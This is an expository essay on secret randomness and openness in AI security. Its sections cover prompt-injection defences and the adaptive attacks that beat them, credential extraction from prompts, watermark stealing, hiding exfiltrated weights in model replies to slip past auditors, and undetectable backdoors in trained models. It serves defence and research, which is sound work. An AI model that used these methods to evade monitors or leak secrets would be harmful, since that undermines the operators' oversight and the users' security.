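| Model | Error without tool | Error with tool | Use of tool in the game when k was above 2 | Could an opponent profit? |
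|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | nearly always | not detectably |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% | not detectably |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% | yes |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% | yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 38% at k = 8 | yes |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% | yes |

When the odds were stated, all six models did about as well as perfect players would have in so few trials. In the game, however, an opponent could still earn roughly 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of them. Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of its decisions when k was 2, but almost stopped using it when a larger prize made Top more attractive. Nemotron nearly always used the tool but still got the odds wrong. Operators should therefore set the odds and require a draw, rather than leave either to the model.

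The tool also needs a good seed. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run code to pick random values, the same values kept coming up, probably because the environment started every program with the same seed. Telling the models to seed the generator from the clock fixed this for those that followed the instruction. But the time is a poor secret, because an opponent often knows roughly when the system acted. Gu and colleagues recommend a sampler that runs outside the model and keeps its place in the sequence between calls.

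Even when a selection is perfectly random, the model's behavior can reveal it. Suppose a program randomly selects refund claims for a person to check, and a language model writes to the customers. If the model's letters are slightly more formal when a check is coming, a fraudster can learn to spot the difference and withdraw those claims before the check. Changing the seed changes which claims are selected, but the letters still reveal them. The operators could send everyone the same letter, or tell the model about the check only after the customer can no longer withdraw.

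Other choices may need their own random draws. For example, a model told to inspect server C might always read the login records first, which gives an intruder time to erase traces elsewhere. Testers can look for such habits by collecting what an opponent would see before acting and training a program to guess the draw from it. If the program guesses better than the published odds allow, the model's behavior is revealing the draw.

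### Watermarks

A text *watermark* is a hidden statistical signal that lets someone with the key recognise a model's text. Watermarks show whether outsiders can learn a key from a sampler's output, because the provider uses the key for a long time and outsiders can collect as much of the text as they like.

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) describes a watermark that keeps the model's probabilities and changes only the source of the random draws used to choose each token. Each answer begins with ordinary random draws. Once these have produced enough unpredictable text, the system feeds that text and the secret key into a pseudorandom function, which supplies the remaining draws. Anyone with the key can recompute those draws and check that the text matches them. Without the random start, the same prompt would always get the same answer, and a user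 would notice.

They proved that without the key, no feasible computation can distinguish watermarked text from the model's ordinary text, even if a user chooses each prompt after reading the earlier answers. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. An answer must contain enough randomness to carry the signal, so a model can't watermark a reply when only one reply is possible.

Other watermarks use the key to make some tokens more likely. In a well-known design by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, also from 2023, the key selects a list of favoured tokens at each position, and the sampler picks them more often than it would without the watermark. This makes detection simple, but outsiders can measure the bias too. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev reported in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) that for under $50 an attacker could learn enough from a model's answers to forge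 or remove such watermarks, with an average success rate of over 80%.

Both kinds of key are easy to replace for new text, although the provider has to keep the old ones to recognise old text. Only the key that leaves the odds unchanged has a proof that users can't extract it. But the proof compares the marked text with the model's usual text, so the watermark doesn't correct any bias the model already had. GPT-4o with this watermark would still answer 42 about 78% of the time. Someone without the key can also remove the watermark by rewriting the text in their own words.

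### Separators and check words

Some defences put a secret in the prompt, where the model reads it. They are meant to stop *prompt injection*. An assistant that summarises emails, for example, receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's email as one text. If the email contains its own instructions, the model may follow those instead.

One common precaution is to put markers around the stranger's text and tell the model not to obey anything between them. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, pick a new pair of markers at random for every request. In line with Kerckhoffs's principle, they assume that the attacker may know the whole list of n pairs but not which one is in use. If he guesses the pair, they count the defence as broken. If he guesses wrong, he still succeeds with some average probability q. His total chance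 is

1/n + (1 − 1/n) × q.

With 100 pairs and q = 5%, this is 1% + 4.95% = 5.95%. A longer list can remove only the first 1%. The other 4.95% comes from attacks that succeed without the secret, and depends on how well the model respects markers in general. Long rows of ordinary symbols with labels such as "BEGIN" did best, while emoji never brought q below 10%. An emoji can be just as hard to guess, so the difference comes from the model's learned behaviour.

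Wang and colleagues tested the defence with 1,200 attacks of 12 known types. LLaMA-3 was the easiest model to attack, with a success rate of 8.17%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 with 4.28%. The rates for the two OpenAI models were lower, at 1.92% for GPT-4 and 1.83% for GPT-3.5. As with resubmitted pictures, repetition helps the attacker. If each email had an independent 1.92% chance of success, sending 50 would give him a 62% chance of at least one success.

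The markers pass both tests for a secret because the system draws a new pair for every request, but most successful attacks don't need them.

Secret check words fail in the same way, but more dramatically. Before the assistant reads a stranger's text, a second model receives the text along with an instruction to ignore it and repeat a secret word. If the second model doesn't repeat the word, it has presumably followed instructions in the text, and the system rejects the text. The strongest versions use a model trained to be especially easy to distract, and they detected earlier attacks almost perfectly.

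*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed for this defence. Detection fell to as little as 1.5%, and the assistant followed the attacker's instructions up to 88% of the time. The attacker did not have the model's weights and never learned the secret word, so changing the word more often or making it longer would not have helped. As with the Go programs, near-perfect results against old attacks were a poor guide to performance against an opponent who had studied the defence.

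### Passwords in prompts

Operators sometimes also put real credentials in the prompt so that the model can use them. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave a model a login token, a database identifier and an emergency code. An automated attacker tried to extract them, sending ten messages a round and adapting to the replies.

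With only their built-in safeguards, three leading models leaked all three secrets. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 did so within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took up to 300 rounds to reveal all three in one reply, so its training slowed the attack but didn't prevent it.

The researchers compared nine configurations, all on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. One had no defence, and five had a single defence, such as a rule against revealing credentials or a screen for suspicious messages. After 25 rounds, each of these five had leaked something, but none had had what the researchers call a critical leak, a score of at least 0.9 out of 1. In longer tests, all five had a critical leak, after 39 to 277 rounds. The one that lasted longest had leaked only a scrap of its instructions in the first 25 rounds, so a tester who stopped there would have thought it nearly secure.

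Another defence used ordinary code, rather than the model's judgement, to compare each reply with the text of the prompt and block it if any of that text appeared. This filter leaked nothing in three runs of 5,000 attacks, and neither did a configuration that combined it with all the other defences. When the researchers removed the filter from the combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks produced a leak. The worst leak scored 0.1, and a single credential counts for 0.3, so these attacks revealed only the assistant's name or fragments of its instructions.

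The score of zero needs some caution because both the filter and the scoring program look for exact matches. If a reply had described a secret in other words or in code, neither would have detected it. Most of the researchers also work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing. But the filter's main advantage is that no message can get it to make an exception, and that doesn't depend on the score.

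Operators can replace a credential in a prompt within minutes, but it is clearly extractable, and the new one will leak the same way. Deep and colleagues advise keeping credentials out of prompts where possible. A separate program can hold the password and log in when the model requests it, so the model never has the password to reveal. The same advice applies to the seed of a system that acts at random. If the seed is in the prompt, one successful extraction exposes every future draw, whereas a model that receives only the current draw can leak only that one.

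## Generating the seed and auditing a system that keeps it secret

Keeping the seed away from the model helps only if the seed is also hard for an opponent to guess. Outsiders also need some way to check that the system uses that seed.

### A poker shuffle seeded from the clock

In the late 1990s, the gambling site PlanetPoker published the procedure its software used to shuffle cards, to show that its games were fair. Arkin, Hill and colleagues (1999), who worked for a software security company, read it and found they could work out every player's cards during a game.

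A deck of 52 cards has 52! possible orders, or about 2²²⁶. The program's generator took a 32-bit seed, so it could produce at most 2³² of them, about 4.3 billion. The seed was the number of milliseconds since midnight, which limited it to 86.4 million values. Arkin and colleagues reduced the possibilities to about 200,000 by synchronising their clock with the server's.

The cheat could then identify the shuffle from five cards, their own two and the first three that the dealer turned face up. There are about 312 million ways to deal five cards in order, so the chance that any wrong seed among the 200,000 also matched those cards was less than 1 in 1,000. A PC of the time could test about two million seeds a minute, so the search took a few seconds. After the first successful search, the program could track the server's clock closely enough to find the seed of each later game in under a second.

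The published code also made some orders of the deck more likely than others. It went through the deck and swapped each card with one chosen at random from any position. With three cards, that makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely series of swaps. Three cards have six possible orders, and 27 is not divisible by 6, so three of the orders come up 5 times in 27 and the other three 4 times. Swapping each card only with itself or a later card removes the bias.

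The software company changed its algorithm after Arkin and colleagues contacted it. They recommended publishing a sound algorithm and using a 64-bit seed, which they expected to withstand almost any search. Designers now use at least 128 bits.

### Default seeds in machine-learning libraries

Some software still takes seeds from the clock. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, surveyed the random number generators in popular machine-learning libraries and found very different default seeds:

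| Library | Default seed |
|---|---|
| Keras | the fixed text "global_seed" |
| TensorFlow's version of Keras | a random number from 1 to 1 billion |
| TensorFlow Privacy, for noise added to combined results | the system clock |
| PyTorch | the operating system's random source, or the clock on 32-bit Windows |
| NumPy | the operating system's random source |
| JAX | none, so the user has to supply one |

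Defaults like these help researchers repeat an experiment. But if the patrol program used Keras's default seed for its draws, anyone who ran the published program would get the police's schedule. A seed from 1 to 1 billion is little better, because it has only 30 bits.

Prabhu and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit a clock-based seed in TensorFlow Federated, which trains a shared model on data from many devices. The server adds random noise to the combined results so that nobody can reconstruct one person's data, and it seeds that noise with its start time in microseconds. An attacker who knows the start time to within ten seconds has ten million possible seeds to try, equivalent to about 23 bits. With the right seed, the attacker can compute the noise and subtract it.

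A system needs a strong generator as well as a good seed. NumPy's seeds come from a secure source, but its generators are not cryptographic. Only two of the surveyed libraries, both for protecting private data, offered cryptographic randomness, and one of them leaves it off by default because it is slower. So a designer can't rely on a library's defaults for either the seed or the generator.

### Tampered noise

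An attacker might also alter the generator itself. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) demonstrates this attack on randomised smoothing, whose certificates assume Gaussian noise. The attack modifies NumPy's default generator, and one version makes some of the negative noise values positive.

The classifier's accuracy hardly changed, but many of its certificates became wrong. At the strongest setting, which made all the noise positive, the certified distance for one CIFAR-10 picture was 81 times what it should have been. That setting is fairly easy to detect. At a much subtler setting, the largest error was 18-fold, and about 9% of the pictures got a distance that was too large by a factor of more than 1.5.

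The US standards agency NIST publishes 15 statistical tests for random bits. A good generator should pass each at least 980 times in 1,000. The simplest test compares the numbers of ones and zeros. On samples of a million bits, the subtle version passed it only 299 times, so the tests detected it. But NIST's recommended minimum for that test is 100 bits, and the pass rate dropped clearly only above 100,000 bits, so an auditor who used short samples would have approved the generator.

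Small biases take large samples to find. If the patrol's odds were off by one percentage point, an auditor would need roughly 10,000 draws to notice. And no sample, however large, can show whether someone has kept a copy of the seed, because the output looks equally random either way. Dahiya and colleagues cite the example of Dual EC, a generator that the National Security Agency pushed into an official standard. Researchers suspected a backdoor early on, but the security company RSA still made it the default in a widely used library.

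### What an auditor can check without the live seed

An auditor can do much of her work without the live seed, because she can test the published program on seeds of her own. To check that the installed generator matches the published one, she runs a copy of the installed software on a test seed and compares the output with a known correct answer. The AES standard includes examples for this purpose.

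She then has to find out whether the live system ran that software on the days that matter, with a seed that nobody changed along the way. The police can prove this to her later if they *commit* to the seed beforehand:

1. On Sunday, the police pick a random 128-bit seed s and publish its hash, c = H(s). H is a public cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into 256 bits.
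2. Each morning, the program computes the gate from s and the date, and the police record where the patrol went.
3. The following Sunday, they publish s and start using a new seed, to which they have also committed.
4. Anyone can now check that H(s) equals c, run the published program for the seven dates and compare the results with the record.

The hash keeps the seed secret because nobody can feasibly work back from c to s. It also stops the police from changing the seed later, because nobody can feasibly find a second seed with the same hash. The secret has to be long, though. If the police committed to Monday's gate by publishing the hash of the word "north", the smuggler could hash "north" and "south" and see which matched. Hashing the word together with a long random string would prevent this.

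Suppose the program picks the north gate for Thursday when run with the published seed, but the record shows the patrol at the south gate. Then someone overrode the program or ran a different one, and the police have to explain why. If the program's choice also depends on camera images, the police need to commit to those as well, since otherwise they could invent images that make the program pick the south gate.

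Revealing the seed does the police little harm, because the smuggler has already seen where the patrol went. In other systems, old draws may be sensitive. If a company randomly selects refund claims to check, revealing the seed would reveal every claim it had checked.

### Seed grinding

A commitment proves that the police kept the same seed, but not that they picked it at random. Before publishing c, a corrupt officer could try seeds until he found one that left the north gate unguarded on Friday, which is called *seed grinding*. The commitment, the generator and the record would all still pass inspection. The patrol goes south a third of the time, so he would need three tries on average. Finding a seed that keeps the patrol away from the north gate all week would take about 3⁷ = 2,187 tries, which a computer can do in well under a second.

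The police can prevent it by adding a public value b that nobody could have known when they committed to s. For example, they could commit on Sunday morning and have someone roll dice in public that evening. The program then uses H(s, b), the hash of the two values together, as its seed. The officer can't search for a convenient s because b isn't known until after the commitment. The smuggler still can't compute the draws, since s is secret.

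With only one die, the officer would need to try about 3⁶ = 729 values of s to find one that left the north gate unguarded on Friday whichever of the six numbers came up. Fifty dice give about 129 bits of randomness, which rules this out.

Besides dice, the seed can come from a coin-flipping protocol, an idea from the cryptographer Manuel Blum. Several parties each commit to a random value, then reveal their values and combine them. The result is random if at least one party was honest.

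Such schemes need a rule for people who don't reveal their value. After the dice roll, the officer knows the whole week's gates before anyone else. If he dislikes them, he might claim to have lost s and ask to start again. One restart would raise his chance of an unguarded north gate on Friday from 1/3 to 5/9. Auditors should therefore treat a missing seed as a failed audit.

### Proving one draw at a time

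With a commitment, nobody can check Monday's draw until the police reveal the seed for the whole week. A *verifiable random function*, which Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Salil Vadhan introduced in 1999, lets the police prove each draw separately. They keep a secret key and publish a matching public key. For every input, such as a date, the secret key gives one output and a proof that it is correct. Anyone can check the proof with the public key, but the proof doesn't help them predict the output for another date.

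One version uses RSA. In a toy example, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the secret key is 7, and a public hash function turns Monday's date into 5.

1. The police compute 5⁷ = 78,125 and divide by 33. The remainder, 14, is the proof.
2. They hash 14 to get the random number that decides the gate.
3. After the patrol, they publish the 14.
4. Anyone can compute 14³ = 2,744 and divide by 33. The remainder is 5, which matches Monday's date, so the proof is valid. Hashing 14 then gives the number that decided the gate.

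No other number from 0 to 32 passes the check, so the police can't choose between several valid draws. Real keys replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits, which stops outsiders from working out the secret key. With such a function, the refund company could prove to a customer that a random draw selected his claim, without revealing anything about the others.

An operator could still try many keys and publish the one that gives the output he wants, so the input should include a public random value that appears only after he has registered his key. Unlike a commitment, which needs only a hash function, these functions depend on public-key cryptography, often on elliptic curves, which may be affected by the flaws that AI models found in late 2026.

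### Lotteries and automated decisions

In the law review article *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed using such tools in public administration. They wanted authorities to be able to prove *procedural regularity*, meaning that an authority had fixed a rule in advance and applied it to everyone. One of their examples was the US diversity visa lottery. In 2011, the State Department cancelled the results because, due to a programming error, most of the winners came from the first two days of applications.

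In their scheme, the agency commits to its rule and data before making any decisions. It then publishes each decision with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the decision follows from the committed rule and data without revealing either. A lottery also needs a seed that the agency can't choose freely, or an official could rerun the program until a friend won.

A system built on Kerckhoffs's principle keeps less secret, because its rule is public. But proving that an agency followed its rule doesn't show that the rule is good.

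### Rerunning a language model's replies

Zero-knowledge proofs are practical for a lottery but very slow for large AI models. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) put the time at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models on the scale of LLaMA-2. They propose logging every prompt, reply and seed, and having a separate trusted computer rerun a random sample.

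The assumed attacker has taken over a company's server and is smuggling out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary replies. This requires changing some of the tokens that the model and seed would have produced. Rounding errors make even legitimate reruns differ slightly, so the check estimates how likely each token is under such errors and flags the implausible ones. Some data could still leak, but at the rate possible with a 30-billion-parameter model, stealing a terabyte of weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

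Rinberg and colleagues assume that nobody can alter the log, and that the attacker can neither predict nor influence which replies the auditor will rerun. Suppose she reruns 1% of replies and 500 of them contain stolen data. If she picks at random, the chance that she misses all 500 is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If the attacker can predict her choices, he puts the data only in replies she won't rerun, and she finds nothing. The auditor therefore needs a secret seed of her own, generated and protected as carefully as the one she is checking.

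The attacker must not be able to choose the model's seed. If he could, he would need to try only about 256 seeds to get a reply whose hash began with the byte he wanted to send. The model would have generated that reply from the chosen seed, so a rerun would match it. Rinberg and colleagues exclude this attack in their formal model by drawing the seed at random before the attacker acts.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

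Suspicion of seed grinding can do damage even if no grinding took place. In 2000, NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, each computed from a published 20-byte seed with a hash function. The hash stopped the designers from choosing a curve first and then finding a seed for it, but they could still have tried many seeds and kept one whose curve they wanted. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining them. The best available story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had hashed a joke about giving him and a colleague a raise.

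Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, recounts that in 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described how someone with 70 bits of freedom in choosing the seed could have aimed for a hypothetical class of weak curves. Specialists were not seriously concerned, but the theory that someone had done this appealed to many other people. Valsorda thinks the theory harmed confidence in sound systems, and he offered a bounty for finding the seeds' origin.

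In October 2026, Anthropic's model Claude found how the curve seeds had been generated. Someone had initialized an ordinary random number generator from the clock and drawn 20-byte seeds until one gave a suitable curve. For P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Valsorda wrote his own version of the program and got the same seeds.

This limits how much grinding was possible. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, which gives 26 bits of freedom. The program also skipped about half of the valid seeds, for unknown reasons. Valsorda allows for this by assuming the agency could pick any of the first 16 suitable curves for each second, which adds 4 bits. The total of 30 bits is far too little for the method that Bernstein and Lange described.

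A clock seed ruined the poker site's shuffle because a secret seed has to be hard to guess. A public seed should have an origin that others can reproduce and that left its author little choice, so a clock seed was reassuring here. If the agency had published its program and the times in 2000, experts could have checked them and avoided about 25 years of speculation. The discovery doesn't rule out weaknesses that elliptic curves share regardless of their seeds, and those weaknesses became the concern in December.

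### Backdoors in a fully published model

Training a neural network also requires random numbers, for example to set its starting weights. Someone who controls these numbers may be able to control the finished model in a way outsiders can't detect, even if they can inspect every weight.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a *backdoor key*, which lets it tell any customer how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves the loan.

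Their first construction adds a digital signature check to an ordinary model. The altered model treats part of each application as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the company wants. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find even one application on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. However, the construction does not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the code, so publishing the design gives outsiders a chance to spot it.

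The second construction withstands publication. It uses a simple kind of network with one hidden layer of m units. Each unit multiplies the input x by random weights gᵢ, adds a random number bᵢ and takes a cosine. Training only sets how much each unit counts, wᵢ. The decision depends on whether this sum is positive or negative:

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)).

The company follows the training procedure exactly, except that it picks the weights gᵢ so that adding the backdoor key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a turn, instead of drawing them honestly. Half a turn reverses the sign of a cosine, so a sum of −0.8 becomes about 0.8 and a refusal becomes an approval.

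Distinguishing these weights from honestly trained ones is as hard as solving certain lattice problems, which also underlie much of the newest cryptography. If those problems are hard, the bank has no feasible way to detect the backdoor, even with the code, the training data, the weights and all the random numbers the company used. No test can certify that such a model resists adversarial examples either, because a robust model and a backdoored one would look the same.

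*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, a 2026 paper on extending the result, points out that the proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. The key is also easy to steal once the company uses it, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that in the lattice-based version, people without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the company can with it, so the hidden backdoor gives the company no special power.

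Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor for networks with many layers. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The company changes only how it draws the matrix. It can then alter any input substantially while the output stays almost the same, which might let it pass off one item as another. Under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody can feasibly do this without the key. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than guessing whether the backdoor is there.

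Others have adapted the 2022 method to ordinary image classifiers. In one test in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the trigger made a backdoored network label pictures of ships as trucks 93% of the time, compared with 33% for a clean network. The backdoored network's accuracy on normal pictures was 91%, compared with 94% for the clean one.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data can't hide a backdoor this well. If the training procedure can learn from labelled examples which inputs trigger the backdoor, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn this too by running the same procedure. In line with Kerckhoffs's principle, the proof assumes that the procedure is public. The defender still has to obtain the examples, which may be difficult when triggers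 are rare. In experiments on four language models, the attack and the defence either both worked or both failed.

Kaneko's proof doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or control the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank supply the random numbers, that the company prove it drew them properly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. Unlike a patrol's live seed, these numbers don't need to stay secret. The bank and the company could agree on a short public seed by coin flipping and stretch it with a standard generator, so that the company couldn't craft thousands of weights.

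The bank would still need proof that the company trained the model from that seed. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. It also requires a standard training procedure, which the bank may not have if it hired the company for its expertise.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The bank may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that this is possible for some tasks, using ideas related to *random self-reducibility*, a way of answering one question from the answers to randomly chosen ones.

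In a simple example, the correct answers follow a rule f with f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), and the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs. To get the answer for x, the bank picks a random r, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If the inputs are numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock, x + r is as random as r. The model therefore receives two random inputs instead of the one the company prepared, and the result is right at least 98% of the time, whatever backdoor the model contains.

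This works only because the bank knows a rule that the true answers obey, and nobody knows such a rule for deciding whether a picture shows a truck. Randomised smoothing needs weaker assumptions. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that it blocks any backdoor whose alterations to the input are much smaller than the noise. But if the company knows the noise level, it can design a backdoor that uses larger alterations, and enough noise to block those might make the model useless.

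## What to disclose when the design has unknown flaws

Unlike backdoors, most flaws in a learned system get there by accident, and its makers publish it without knowing about them. If the patrol's cameras miss trucks of a certain colour, publication gives honest testers a chance to find and report the flaw, but it also gives smugglers a chance to find it. The dissenters in Saltzer and Schroeder's footnote, who thought that hiding a sound design makes attacks harder, therefore have a stronger case when the design is unsound. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) favour openness in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, but concede that attackers who don't know how a system works must first find out.

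### Who finds the flaw first

*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models the problem as a game between people who search for flaws. Well-meaning searchers report flaws so the makers can fix them, and malicious ones exploit or sell them. Each searcher picks one system to examine. An open system costs nothing to examine, while a closed one costs k because its makers hide how it works and may sue people who look. The first to find a flaw gets a reward, which is usually larger for a malicious searcher because ransoms pay better than bug bounties.

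A simplified version has one open system, one closed system and two equally skilled searchers, each with a 20% chance of being malicious. A find is worth 10 to a malicious searcher and 4 to a well-meaning one, and k is 2. If both examine the same system, each has an even chance of finding the flaw first. Suppose malicious searchers choose the closed system and well-meaning ones the open system:

- A malicious searcher has a rival on the closed system 20% of the time, so he finds the flaw first with probability 0.9 and expects 10 × 0.9 − 2 = 7. On the open system he would expect 10 × 0.6 = 6.
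- A well-meaning searcher expects 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 on the open system. On the closed one she would expect 4 × 0.9 − 2 = 1.6.

Neither the malicious searcher nor the well-meaning one wants to switch. The malicious searcher finds the closed system's flaw 36% of the time and never finds the open system's flaw. The well-meaning searcher finds the open system's flaw 96% of the time.

The cost doesn't separate real searchers so neatly. In Park and Park's fuller models, searchers differ in skill and motivation, nobody knows how many there are, and malicious searchers tend to, but don't always, value a find more. The cost still deters people who don't expect a large reward, and a larger share of those who remain are malicious. Park and Park prove that, in every equilibrium with one open and one closed system, the first person to find a flaw is more likely to be malicious if the system is closed.

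That result applies only if somebody finds the flaw, and perhaps nobody will look. Suppose the closed system in the example costs 6 to examine instead of 2. A malicious searcher would earn 10 − 6 = 4 by examining it alone, but expects 5 from competing on the open system. Both searchers therefore choose the open system. A malicious searcher finds its flaw first 20% of the time, while nobody finds the closed system's flaw. So secrecy can work if few people are searching and the system is expensive enough to examine.

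As the number of searchers grows, competition on the open system lowers everyone's expected reward there until someone finds the closed system worth the cost of examining. Park and Park prove that with enough searchers, a closed system is more likely overall than an open one to have its flaw found first by a malicious searcher, provided that malicious searchers are more common among the most highly motivated. When 20% of searchers are malicious, they estimate that an average of ten searchers is enough if well-meaning searchers value a find half as much on average as malicious ones, examining the closed system costs half of a malicious searcher's average reward, and the most skilled searcher is twice as likely to win as the least skilled. The estimate can exceed 4,000 if the two groups have nearly the same motivation, though these figures are cautious upper limits.

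All this is theory, and Park and Park know of no rigorous empirical study of the question. It also depends on assumptions that a learned system may not meet:

- Many people are searching. A widely used spam filter will attract them, but one airport's patrol scheduler may not.
- At least some well-meaning searchers can examine an open system for free. If everyone has to pay something, the proof for very large numbers of searchers no longer holds, although Park and Park expect the result to survive at realistic numbers. Testing a large model thoroughly takes a lot of computing, so publishing it doesn't make the search free.
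- A well-meaning find leads to a repair.

### Reports that don't lead to repairs

Park and Park do not model what happens after a flaw is discovered. They note that AI tools now find flaws faster than developers can check and repair them, so a backlog is growing. They think this would strengthen their result, because reporting a flaw becomes less rewarding if nobody fixes it, and exploiting one may become more rewarding. But that argument is about who finds the flaw first, and if a report becomes public and the repair fails, attackers can learn from the report where to look.

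In the first example, suppose attackers exploit every reported flaw whose repair fails. The closed system has a 36% chance of harm. The open system's chance is 96% multiplied by the fraction of repairs that fail, so openness increases the risk when more than 37.5% of repairs fail.

A programmer can often fix an ordinary bug by changing a few lines, but fixing a learned flaw may require new training data, another training run and more testing. Even then, the repair may cover only the cases in the new data, as happened when KataGo's developers trained it against ring attacks. Hall and colleagues mention Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison for AI than computer security, because vulnerabilities are hard to fix in both AI and biosecurity.

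People can also respond to a flaw by relying on the system less. Hall and colleagues describe how this happened with *anonymisation*, the removal of identifying details from data about people. Organisations published supposedly anonymous census records, Netflix histories and student data until researchers showed they could identify individuals in such data. Nobody has found a way to make anonymity perfect, but organisations now seem less willing to publish data that would do harm if someone identified the people in it. The research also led to *differential privacy*, a mathematical framework for measuring some of the risks.

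Flaws in bounded systems are easier to work around, because a person or a simple rule can take over one part of the task. If a tester reports that the cameras miss green trucks, the police can stop every green truck by hand while the developer retrains the model. Arranging this takes time, which is a reason for *coordinated disclosure*, where the finder tells the developer privately and publishes after a delay. For a learned flaw, the delay should last until the developer has tested a repair or set up a workaround.

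Hall and colleagues also point to differences between AI and other software that affect what a developer can safely publish. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may be private, so outsiders can't assess it from the untrained model alone. And if a developer publishes the measure that a system optimises, people may start gaming it. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research for a system that becomes less useful just because its workings are public.

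If a company publishes how its fraud filter scores refund claims, fraudsters can write claims that score well. Secret randomness helps if the company also checks at least 5% of claims at random, whatever their score, because fraudsters can't tailor a claim to avoid random selection. At a 5% rate, if a fraudster submits 20 perfectly tailored claims, there is a 64% chance that the company checks at least one.

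Security engineers also publish a *threat model*, which lists the attacks a system should withstand and under what conditions. Hall and colleagues want AI developers to be as thorough about what their systems don't guarantee, so that anyone who thinks of a new attack can check whether the design covers it. For the patrol, such a document might list fog as a condition in which nobody has tested the cameras. This would help a smuggler who reads it, but the police would also know to send an officer to the gate on foggy days.

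### Secrets that survive one attack

Before Park and Park, the law professor Peter Swire had asked why security experts distrust secrecy while soldiers rely on it. In the abstract of an early version, Swire, in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, compares a military base, which nobody expects to reveal where its booby traps are, with software whose developer has to reveal a good deal of code before others will trust it. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorts disclosures by how much they help each side:

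| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

How much secrecy helps depends largely on how often attackers can try. A hidden pit may stop the first intruder, but it won't stop the second if he saw what happened. According to Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), Swire uses L for the amount an attacker learns from each attempt. Firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms can be attacked repeatedly with little effort, so Swire expects secrecy to protect them less than it protects a military base.

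Spammers can repeatedly test a spam filter, just as attackers can a firewall, so hiding its design would delay them only briefly. But someone planning a single attack on an airport can't practise on the real patrol, so he may still not know a hidden detail of the schedule when he attacks.

Swire also considers how defenders receive the information. Disclosure helps them more when a system has many independent users, nobody can reach only the honest ones, and no central authority can order them to fix it. A fraud filter installed at thousands of banks meets all three conditions. An airport police force gains less from telling the public, because it can quietly tell its own officers to stop green trucks. It can still give outside testers access under an agreement. This makes flaws easier to find for people who will report them, without helping everyone else, but the force then depends on having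 chosen good testers.

Some facts about a design give attackers little help. In the experiments by Fenaux and colleagues, announcing that a classifier had a defence worsened its owner's results by about one percentage point at most. Swire, like Kerckhoffs, makes an exception for keys, passwords and safe combinations, which defenders should never disclose.

### Secret weights as a key

A developer worried about unknown flaws might publish the code, the training method and the test results, and treat the weights as the key. Weights look a bit like a key, since they are a long string of numbers and nobody can run the model without them. Carlini and colleagues' two tests are whether such a secret is easy to replace and whether queries reveal it.

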